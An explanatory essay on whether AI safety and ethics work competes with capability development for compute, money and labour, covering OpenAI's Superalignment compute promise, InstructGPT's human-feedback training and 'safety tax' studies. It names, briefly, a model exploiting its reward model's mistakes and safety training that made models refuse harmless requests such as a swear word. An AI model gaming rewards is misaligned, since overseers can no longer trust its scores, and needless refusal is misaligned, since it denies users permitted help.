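# Do AI ethics work and AI capability development compete for the same resources?

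## What ethics work and capability development each need

Organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) do two broad kinds of work on it. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, by training stronger models and finding better ways to train them. Ethics work, broadly defined, aims to make the systems fair, safe, honest and accountable. Checking a loan-scoring program for racial bias is ethics work, and so is removing illegal pictures from a training set. Safety research is the part of ethics work that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Both kinds of work use resources, so a natural worry is that more of one will mean less of the other.

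An equally natural answer is that the two need different resources. Capability development needs computing power and very large amounts of data, while ethics work needs human oversight and good data. If that is right, an organisation can do more of one without doing less of the other.

### The argument from different inputs

The view is strongest when it accepts that ethics work uses some computing power and claims only that something else limits it. A team that wants native speakers of Amharic to judge a chatbot's answers is limited by hiring, while a team that wants to train a larger model is limited by its supply of chips. Each team can then grow to its own limit without taking the resource the other lacks.

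*Safetywashing* (2024), a study of the tests researchers use to measure AI safety, shows that models' general capability scores rise closely with compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. It also cites the "bitter lesson": as compute gets cheaper, methods that can exploit more of it overtake methods tuned to a fixed amount. It therefore recommends that safety research focus on properties and methods that improve safety independently of scale. On this view, more compute raises capability more or less by itself, but safety needs separate work. That work may still need many chips, because a method whose benefit does not depend on a model's size may take hundreds of runs on large models to develop and check.

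*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls a "safety vs. capabilities" framing counterproductive and compares safety researchers to information security engineers, who work alongside other software engineers. It recommends that safety researchers improve safety relative to capability, not only as a by-product of stronger models. This argument is about aims, and two teams with compatible aims can still compete for the same computers.

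The economist Li Gan thinks that ethics work and capability development compete for compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, with each unit going to only one of the three. The assumption has some support in the October 2026 stock-market filing of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Gan quotes its description of the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool". Sharing a pool causes conflict only when compute is scarce, and the filing also describes a shortage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), customers want more compute than the company has.

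The other half of the view, that ethics work depends on people, is also less certain now. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. Over 800 cumulative hours, and for about $18,000 of compute, they closed 97 percent of the performance gap that the task set. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. Anthropic was demonstrating its own product on a problem that a computer could score, and many ethical questions can't be scored that way. Where automatic scoring is possible, though, chips can now do work that used to need researchers, which gives safety teams a reason to want more chips.

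Gan's model is consistent with part of the view. It assumes, though nobody has measured the share, that half of the safety learning at the company's usual level of effort needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from activities such as studying models already in use.

### From raw data to a working product

A large AI model is a long list of adjustable numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers first gather data, much of it text, pictures and code from the internet, and filter out what they do not want. Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, comes next. The program predicts the next piece of a text, compares its prediction with the real text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months.

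The result can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question, let alone decline a dangerous one. To change that, developers train the model further. They show it examples of good answers and reward the answers that human raters prefer, which is called human feedback training. They also let it practise on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the result. They test the model throughout this process, and more intensively before release. Each answer from a trained model requires another run of the program, which engineers call inference. A good deal of inference happens inside the company, since its tests, practice problems and coding agents all depend on it.

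| Stage | What capability development uses | What ethics work uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Very large amounts of data; chips for quality filters | People to decide what is harmful or taken without consent; chips for the filters that find it |
| Pretraining | Large numbers of chips for weeks or months | Chips for comparison models, for instance one trained without certain data |
| Later training | Chips for practice problems; examples written by experts | Human raters, written rules of conduct, chips to train on both |
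| Testing | Chips and staff to measure skills | Chips, outside experts who try to make the model misbehave, and days or weeks before release |
| Inference | Chips to serve customers and run research agents | Chips for programs that watch the model; staff to review what they flag |

For a large model, every kind of ethics work and capability development in the table uses chips, so the two don't need entirely separate resources. The view that they don't compete could still hold if ethics work used only trivial amounts of chips, which would have to be measured. Money is a harder problem for that view because a company pays its raters and its chip suppliers from the same budget. If it spends $10 million on raters, it can't spend that money on chips. Even two kinds of work that share no physical inputs can still compete for money, unless the funding for one comes from a source that would never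 have paid for the other.

Time is scarce too. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay reduces the company's lead over rivals, but it can also save chips. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a company whose compute quadruples every year and that normally uses half of it for capability research. If the company starts the same research programme a year late, it needs only an eighth of its compute to follow the original schedule one year behind, and the rest is free for other uses.

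The right-hand column of the table also groups people with very different needs. To find out whether a loan-scoring program treats two groups of applicants differently, an auditor needs the program's decisions, the applicants' group membership and some record of who repaid. Lenders may not have that information or may not want to share it, but the calculation will run on a laptop. Research on loss of control, the danger that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system, needs far more chips. It covers alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. Researchers want to experiment on the most capable systems, often thousands of times, because those are the systems they worry about. The "different inputs" view therefore fits the auditor quite well but fits the loss-of-control researcher badly.

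### Rival resources, displacement and spillover

Economists call a resource rival if one person's use of it takes it away from another. An hour on a chip is rival, and so are the hours people spend cleaning a dataset. The cleaned dataset is not rival, since any number of teams can train on copies of it.

Suppose a company uses 900 of its 1,000 chips for capability research and 100 for safety research. The safety team has planned a test that needs its 100 chips for five weeks. If managers move 50 of those chips to the capability team, the test takes ten weeks. The five-week delay is the opportunity cost of the move, meaning the value of the best other use of the chips. The move is also a case of displacement, because safety research loses the chips that capability research gains.

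Suppose next that the safety team, while testing, discovers a fault in the training data. Once the fault is fixed, the capability team needs only 850 chips to get the results it would have got from 900. This is a spillover, a benefit that one kind of work brings to the other, and here it frees 50 chips, exactly as many as the safety team had lost. The company gets two results from the same work, but a regulator who wants capability to advance more slowly has to count the discovery as a setback.

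How much ethics work and capability development compete for chips also depends on whether one looks at a single company or at the world's supply. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and the other best-funded developers together probably used less than half. A university group that studies bias can rent chips that no leading company was going to use, whereas a safety team inside one of those companies depends on what its managers allot. Epoch AI adds that the leading companies may take a much larger share of the world's supply within a few years, which would make the university group compete with them for chips.

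### Shares, transfers and measured costs

Claims about whether AI ethics work and capability development compete for resources rest on three kinds of evidence, and people often draw stronger conclusions than that evidence supports.

Anthropic said in a September 2026 statement that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety. Soni reports in the Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the share was 12 percent for research that AI systems carried out themselves. The measurement shows how compute was divided in a single week, from 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

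The share of compute that goes to safety depends on how work is classified. Anthropic put work that served safety and capability equally on the capability side, which makes its 6 percent a cautious figure. Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, who want AI companies to report their compute use regularly, define capability more broadly in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They include any compute with a positive effect on capability, and they list data filtering among the central examples. A filter that removes abusive pictures might then count as capability work, though the people who built it would call it ethics work. The share also depends on the total used. Tom's Hardware calculates from the filing that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If the July week was typical, safety research took roughly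 4 percent of the whole.

A transfer, meaning a recorded move of chips, staff or money from one use to another, comes closer to proving displacement because it shows both a gain and a loss. But a company that announces a doubling of its safety compute may have taken nothing from capability research. In Gan's model, extra safety compute can come from the customers' share without delaying any advance in capability. The company may also be using chips that would otherwise have been idle.

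The third kind of evidence comes from running a system with and without a safeguard and measuring the difference, for instance 3 percent more compute with the safeguard. Such losses in performance, time or money are called an alignment tax. A careful measurement can show that a safeguard uses a rival resource, and how much of it. It does not show what the company gave up to provide that resource, or whether the company uses the safeguard at all.

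Of the three, a small share is probably the one people most often mistake for proof of displacement. In the earlier example, before any chips were moved, the company had 1,000 chips and safety research had 100 of them, or 10 percent. If the company owns 4,000 chips a year later and safety research has 200, its share has halved to 5 percent even though it has twice as many chips. Whether capability research displaced it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If managers had promised the safety team 400 chips and then gave half of them to a larger training run, capability research displaced safety research. If the company could afford the new chips only because its stronger models sold well, the safety team might otherwise have stayed at 100 chips, and capability research helped it grow.

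Spending on compute is growing on this scale. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending roughly triples each year. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic spent at least $1.2 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025 and $5.9 billion in the same period of 2026, while the cost of serving customers more than doubled. When total compute grows this fast, every use can gain at once. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a safety team with a constant 5 percent share also doubles its compute in that time.

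The larger amount of compute may not produce more safety, because the models under study grow too, and an experiment on a larger model takes more chips. Gan's main calculation assumes that safety knowledge grows with safety's share of compute, regardless of the amount. It starts from a deliberately pessimistic judgment, taken from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. When Gan lets the amount count instead, with the safety share still at 5 percent, the chance falls to 59 percent. Neither number is an estimate of the real danger, but the difference between them comes entirely from whether one assumes that a safety team needs a fixed share of a company's chips or just more chips than before.

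## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It did not make clear whether it meant a fixed share of its chips or a fixed amount, and OpenAI was growing so fast that the difference was very large. Within a year, people close to the research told a reporter that it had never received anywhere near 20 percent. This case concerns alignment, a kind of safety research, inside a leading company, so it is only weak evidence about fairness audits or the care of datasets.

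### The Superalignment team

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which also announced its new Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. It hoped to solve the core technical problems in the same four years.

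Training on human feedback works only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, and OpenAI did not expect people to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves. It therefore wanted to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human one, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work.

Building that first system would take chips too, because every part of the work would involve training or running large models. The team wanted AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge alone. It also wanted to find out how a model that has learned from tasks people can check will behave on tasks they can't. It planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings, and to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught the worst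 of them.

The plan is a counterexample to the "different inputs" view. The team wanted chips because it expected human oversight to fail, and hiring more raters would not have fixed that. Leike seems to have been pleased with OpenAI's offer. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes his tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

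### Refused requests and the end of the team

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) describes two ways that teams at OpenAI get compute. The company sets compute budgets every quarter, and between budgets, researchers with a new project can ask for "flex" compute, or extra time on the company's chips. About six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that its regular budget never came close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They also said senior managers routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

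In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people controlling a superintelligence. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Another source said the team had lacked compute from the start. If the five are right, the team lost chips partly because its leader lost an internal fight. The other account suggests that OpenAI never budgeted enough compute to keep its promise, which would be better evidence that the work itself was competing for chips.

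Kahn's sources all spoke anonymously, out of fear for their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike, who resigned on 17 May 2024, a few days after Sutskever announced his departure, complained under his own name. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In the same series of posts he wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He dated the team's difficulties to "the past few months", which fits the five sources' account somewhat better than the sixth's, but he was describing his own team's treatment and gave no figures.

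OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. They wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities". Such tests also use chips, but they help a company decide whether a product is ready to release. Research on systems that did not exist yet had no such immediate use, which probably made the team's requests for chips easier to refuse.

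### Whether the promise was to the team

In a letter dated 22 July 2024, five US senators asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what the actual percentage was (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024).

OpenAI answered yes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, renewed the promise in a letter to the senators, again over several years. Since the senators had asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, OpenAI did not have to give one. Kwon added that the company had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman took the same position in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, writing of "safety efforts across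 the entire company".

OpenAI's 2023 announcement supports part of this. It called the Superalignment team the company's "chief basic research bet" but also said OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute", so the team had no claim to every promised chip. Those other teams, however, were supposed to contribute to the alignment of superintelligence. OpenAI described the new team's research as an addition to its existing work on making ChatGPT safer and on misuse, disinformation and bias. A reader in 2023 would therefore not have expected chips for an abuse filter on ChatGPT to count towards the 20 percent.

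The wider definition makes the promise much easier to keep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company uses 12 percent of its compute on the safety of its current products and 2 percent on superintelligence. If only research on superintelligence counts, the company is 18 percentage points short of its goal. If all safety work counts, it is 6 points short, and it can close some of that gap by reclassifying projects it already planned to run as safety work.

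### The reported 1 to 2 percent

In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Four people who worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it told them that its actual resources were between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the passage on compute in *OpenAI #16*.

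The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. But Farrow and Marantz attribute this percentage only to the four people. Some of the four may also have been Kahn's sources two years earlier, so the two reports may not be independent. Both reports indicate that the team got far less than 20 percent. The exact figure is less certain, because a member of one team may not know how much compute the whole company uses.

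Researchers on the team believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for activities that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Farrow and Marantz also report that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said this, a senior executive had already given up on the promise when OpenAI assured the senators that it was keeping it.

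The promise still gave researchers who cared about safety a reason to stay at OpenAI. Leike told the New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool", and the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. OpenAI also used the announcement to invite machine learning experts from other fields to apply. Safety research may therefore have helped the company recruit and keep staff even while it was losing the competition for chips.

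### What the 20 percent measured

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. The team did not know whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the compute in the last year.

These readings differ so much because the promise referred to compute that OpenAI had already secured, while the company's total was growing fast. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of OpenAI's real use. If the chips secured by July 2023 can do 100 units of computing a year, and OpenAI uses 100 units in the first year and then 200, 400 and 800, it uses 1,500 units over four years. If the promise was for 20 percent of the original 100 units, spread over the whole period, it was for 20 units, or about 1.3 percent of the total.

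| Reading of the promise | Units promised if use doubles yearly | Share of four years' use if it doubles yearly | Share if it triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's computing on the July 2023 chips, spread over four years | 20 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 chips, for all four years | 80 | 5.3% | 2% |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI uses in the four years | 300 | 20% | 20% |

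Doubling is a cautious assumption. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* gives OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in electrical power, as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 0.6 in 2024, with a projection of 1.9 for 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* dates the first two figures to the end of each year. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, about 2 percent of the capacity projected for 2025. The amount OpenAI had "secured" in July 2023 may have included chips under contract that had not arrived. If so, it was larger than the amount in use, and all the shares for the first two readings would be higher.

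Most people outside the company seem to have understood the promise as 20 percent of all OpenAI's compute. The South China Morning Post reported in a headline that the project would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. The senators asked about "20 percent of its computing resources", and Altman wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources" in his 2024 post. All three left out the words "secured to date", although Kwon did refer in his letter to resources that the company "had secured".

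The reported 1 to 2 percent doesn't show that OpenAI delivered what it had literally promised, even though it is close to the 1.3 percent in the table. The 1.3 percent is an average over four years of growth, and the team existed for only about ten months. In the first year of the illustration, a quarter of the smallest promise would be 5 units out of 100, or 5 percent, which is well above the reported share.

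The reported figure is consistent with the promise only if most of the compute was due at the end. If the team received 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years, OpenAI would still owe between 14 and 17 units in the fourth. By then it would be using 800 units a year, so this would be about 2 percent of that year's compute. The four years end in July 2027, and other teams' work on superintelligence also counts toward the promise. On this reading, nobody can yet show that OpenAI broke its promise, even though the team most closely associated with it had to stop work in 2024.

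### Refusals outside safety research

Later reporting suggests that OpenAI also refused compute to researchers outside safety. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a February 2026 Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, draws on interviews with ten current and former employees. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits". According to several people close to the company, those who did not work on large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, were often refused compute or given too little to test their ideas. People on the teams behind Sora, which generates video, and DALL-E, which generates images, also felt neglected.

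Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it already knew. This was capability research, but people close to him said that the leadership rejected his requests for more compute and staff. He left in January 2026. People familiar with the dispute said that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language model design was more promising.

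OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected the employees' account. He said that "long-term, foundational research" still received most of the company's compute and investment and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. He and the employees could both be right if most of that research was on language models. Chen did not define the category in his statement, so his claim is as hard to check as the 20 percent promise.

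The Financial Times report weakens the case that OpenAI singled out safety, because hostility to safety can't explain why it refused Tworek or the Sora team. The refusals fit better with a preference for work that would soon improve the main product. However, the report covers a later period, after Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 over the need to improve ChatGPT, and OpenAI may have given side projects more compute in 2023. The report also gives no figure for the safety teams' compute in that later period. Whatever the reasons, refusing the safety researchers is harder to defend because OpenAI had publicly promised them compute.

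### Competition for chips and an unmeasured promise

There is good evidence that safety research at OpenAI competed with other uses for chips, even as the company's computing capacity grew quickly. Capacity tripled during 2024, yet the Superalignment team was short of chips that spring, and researchers outside language models were still being refused chips after capacity had roughly tripled again. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, Brockman said in a video that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research. The Decoder reports that the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, believes OpenAI would have grown faster with more compute. OpenAI could therefore have used any chip it gave the Superalignment team to earn revenue or do other research instead.

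The public accounts do not establish whether capability research displaced safety research, because they do not show which jobs ran on the chips that managers refused to the team. The researchers' suspicion about money-making activities points at least partly to customers, the third claimant in Gan's model. Managers can also move resources towards safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it paused its frontier training.

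OpenAI could have made its promise much easier to check by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 2023, how much of the promised 20 percent was due each year, and a rule for which projects counted. Anthropic published its 6 percent figure with exact dates and such a rule.

The unit also matters, because an hour on the oldest cluster provides less computation than an hour on a new one. Epoch AI converts a company's chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used model, based on how many operations each chip can perform. If OpenAI had set a schedule in such a unit, Leike could have shown at a quarterly budget meeting exactly how many chips the company owed his team. Without one, the team depended on its leaders' influence, and Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough to argue successfully for compute.

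## InstructGPT and the cost of training with human feedback

Before he led the Superalignment team, Jan Leike was a team lead on the OpenAI alignment project that produced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team trained it on the judgements of about 40 contractors. The main training runs used less than 2 percent of the compute that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. Few projects fit the "different inputs" view so well, because the scarce input was human judgement.

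Training a model to behave well uses resources, such as chips and raters' hours, and can make the model worse at other tasks. InstructGPT's training used fairly few resources and did fairly little harm to the model's other abilities. In later experiments on reasoning models, one method used almost no resources but greatly reduced performance.

### Demonstrations, rankings and rewards

After pretraining, GPT-3 often continued a question instead of answering it. When OpenAI's researchers asked it what a list in a short program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, though not entirely correctly.

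The training had three steps. In the first, contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts (questions or instructions), most of which the contractors had also written.

In the second step, the model produced between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons between pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. From these comparisons the team trained a reward model, a separate program that gives any answer a score. The scores have a precise meaning:

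probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either. If one answer scores one point higher, the predicted chance that the rater chooses it is 73 percent, and with a two-point difference it is 88 percent.

The third step was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and adjusts itself towards whatever earns a reward. The model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, roughly eight times each, and the reward model scored every answer. Since the reward model only imitates human raters, a model can learn to exploit its mistakes and write answers that score well but that people would dislike. The team therefore subtracted a penalty from each score:

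0.02 × log(probability of the answer under the new model / probability under the model from the first step)

The penalty grows as the new model drifts away from the one that had learned from human examples.

The reward model, trained on the second step's rankings, scored about 256,000 attempts in the third step with no further human rating. This is how a team of 40 could change the behavior of one of the largest language models of its time.

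### The compute and the raters' time

Ouyang and colleagues measure compute in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in one day at a million billion operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, learning from the contractors' examples took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together about 1.8 percent of the pretraining compute.

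This percentage leaves out experimental runs and the reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues write that even with the experimental runs and data collection included, the project cost "a fraction" of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3, which could be much more than 1.8 percent. They concluded that, for the tasks their customers cared about, it was a better use of money to spend more on aligning existing models than to train larger ones.

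The raters were doing capability work too, so they fit the "different inputs" view less well than they appear to from these numbers. While producing the training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and they reversed the order only for the final evaluations. About 7 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model contained sensitive content, and 0.4 percent contained an explicit safety constraint. Most of the raters' time therefore went into making the product better at writing, brainstorming and answering questions. A rater who spends an hour comparing short stories can't spend it looking for prejudice in answers about immigrants, so raters' hours are a rival resource too.

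To save money, OpenAI also had only one contractor judge most comparisons, though contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that more raters per example would have shown where people disagree. They also suggest that when a text affects a minority group, raters from that group should perhaps count for more. Using a single rater probably harmed fairness more than helpfulness, because one person can often tell a clear summary from a muddled one.

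### Who bore the cost of the labour

OpenAI found the InstructGPT contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors seem to have been content. Nineteen answered a voluntary, anonymous survey, and none disagreed that the pay was fair. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups among the respondents, at 22 percent each. But about half of the contractors did not answer, and OpenAI both ran the survey and paid for their work.

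Other workers had a much worse job. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for Time magazine, reported that OpenAI had relied on outsourced labour in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm there, whose employees read and labelled them, according to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content*. Some of the texts described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in graphic detail.

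OpenAI confirmed to Time that these workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which later became part of ChatGPT, MobileSyrup reports. The workers did not rank InstructGPT's answers. OpenAI also called the labeling a necessary step in reducing the violent and sexual material in training data. The labels thus served two kinds of ethics work, filtering data and controlling a finished product.

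The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times as much, under contracts worth about $200,000, according to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*. At that rate, $200,000 would cover 16,000 hours of work, and the workers would take home about $21,000 to $32,000 of it. One of them described the reading as "torture" and said that by Friday he was disturbed from thinking about what he had read. Sama ended all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, because the work was so traumatic.

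The need to spend money on chips can't explain pay this low. The whole $200,000 is about 0.05 percent of the $433 million that Anthropic, then a smaller company than OpenAI, spent on compute in 2023. OpenAI could have paid the workers several times as much and still bought almost as many chips. Human oversight looks cheap beside compute partly because companies have paid so little for it, and a comparison of budgets leaves out the distress of the people who do it.

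### What InstructGPT gained and lost

After the training, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. When the researchers first showed GPT-3 examples of the task, the figure was still 71 percent. Raters even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

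This is a large spillover from alignment to capability, at least if capability means usefulness to customers. A smaller model needs far fewer operations for each answer, so a company that can satisfy its customers with a model a hundredth of the size needs fewer chips to serve them. The small model was better at doing what people asked, which GPT-3 had never learned to do, but it did not know more than GPT-3.

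The ethical gains were uneven, and the method worked best where paying customers also wanted the good behaviour. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When a task required it to use only the text supplied, it made up information 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request it was no less toxic, and when the prompt asked for toxic text it was more toxic. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

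InstructGPT also had an alignment tax. After reinforcement learning, the models did worse than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common sense (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. The team then mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning so that the models kept training on their original task. This reduced all the losses and lifted the models above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, with little effect on the raters' preferences, but they still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Strengthening the penalty for drifting was simpler, but it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

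To recover the lost performance, the team added eight pretraining examples for every attempt at an answer. The 60 petaflop/s-days include the extra compute this required. OpenAI had a strong reason to do this because, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, developers may not adopt a method with a high alignment tax.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar losses in a study by Lin and colleagues, where training with human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, but some of the loss remained.

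### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and some of them have lost much more capability than InstructGPT did. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught three open reasoning models, trained by other groups, to refuse harmful requests. They used two sets of 1,000 training examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed passage of thinking and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long passages of reasoning.

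They measured reasoning as average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and harmfulness as the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer, with another AI model as the judge. These are the results for their main model, s1.1-32B:

| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
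| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before it was trained to reason. The training took ten minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and SafeChain took about fifteen. A capability team would not miss that much computing time, but a company would think hard before releasing a product that had lost 31 percentage points of accuracy. The safety training itself made the model less capable, and a larger safety budget alone would not have prevented that.

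Capability training had also reduced safety. Learning to reason raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 percent, so part of the safety training only repaired that damage.

Huang and colleagues write that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way, but their own results leave room for doubt. After training on SafeChain, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate it) lost only one point on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. They suspect that the loss was small because SafeChain's examples came from a closely related model. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points on GPQA and became very slightly more harmful, so its training failed on both measures. The team also mixed no reasoning problems into the safety training, although mixing in old material had helped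 InstructGPT. The experiments therefore show how much capability a model can lose when the method is crude, and the loss may be much smaller with a careful one.

The measure of harm is also crude. One of the questions the models were supposed to refuse was a request for a Spanish swear word, which would do little harm to answer.

Research from 2026 treats the safety tax as real but reducible. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and accuracy. It also describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning and trains the rest of the model for safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a method that aims to eliminate the loss of reasoning performance by choosing moderately difficult training examples and rewarding answers according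 to verifiable criteria.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models by researchers at Huawei, is evidence against a general rule that better reasoning makes a model less safe. The three models that best resisted attempts to make them misbehave were all reasoning models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers attribute this to the models' ability to reflect on their own answers. The comparison does not directly contradict Huang and colleagues, because it ranks models from different developers and does not show how much accuracy each lost in safety training. The researchers also found that further training and distillation can weaken a model's safety, which is consistent with the jump to 60.4 percent.

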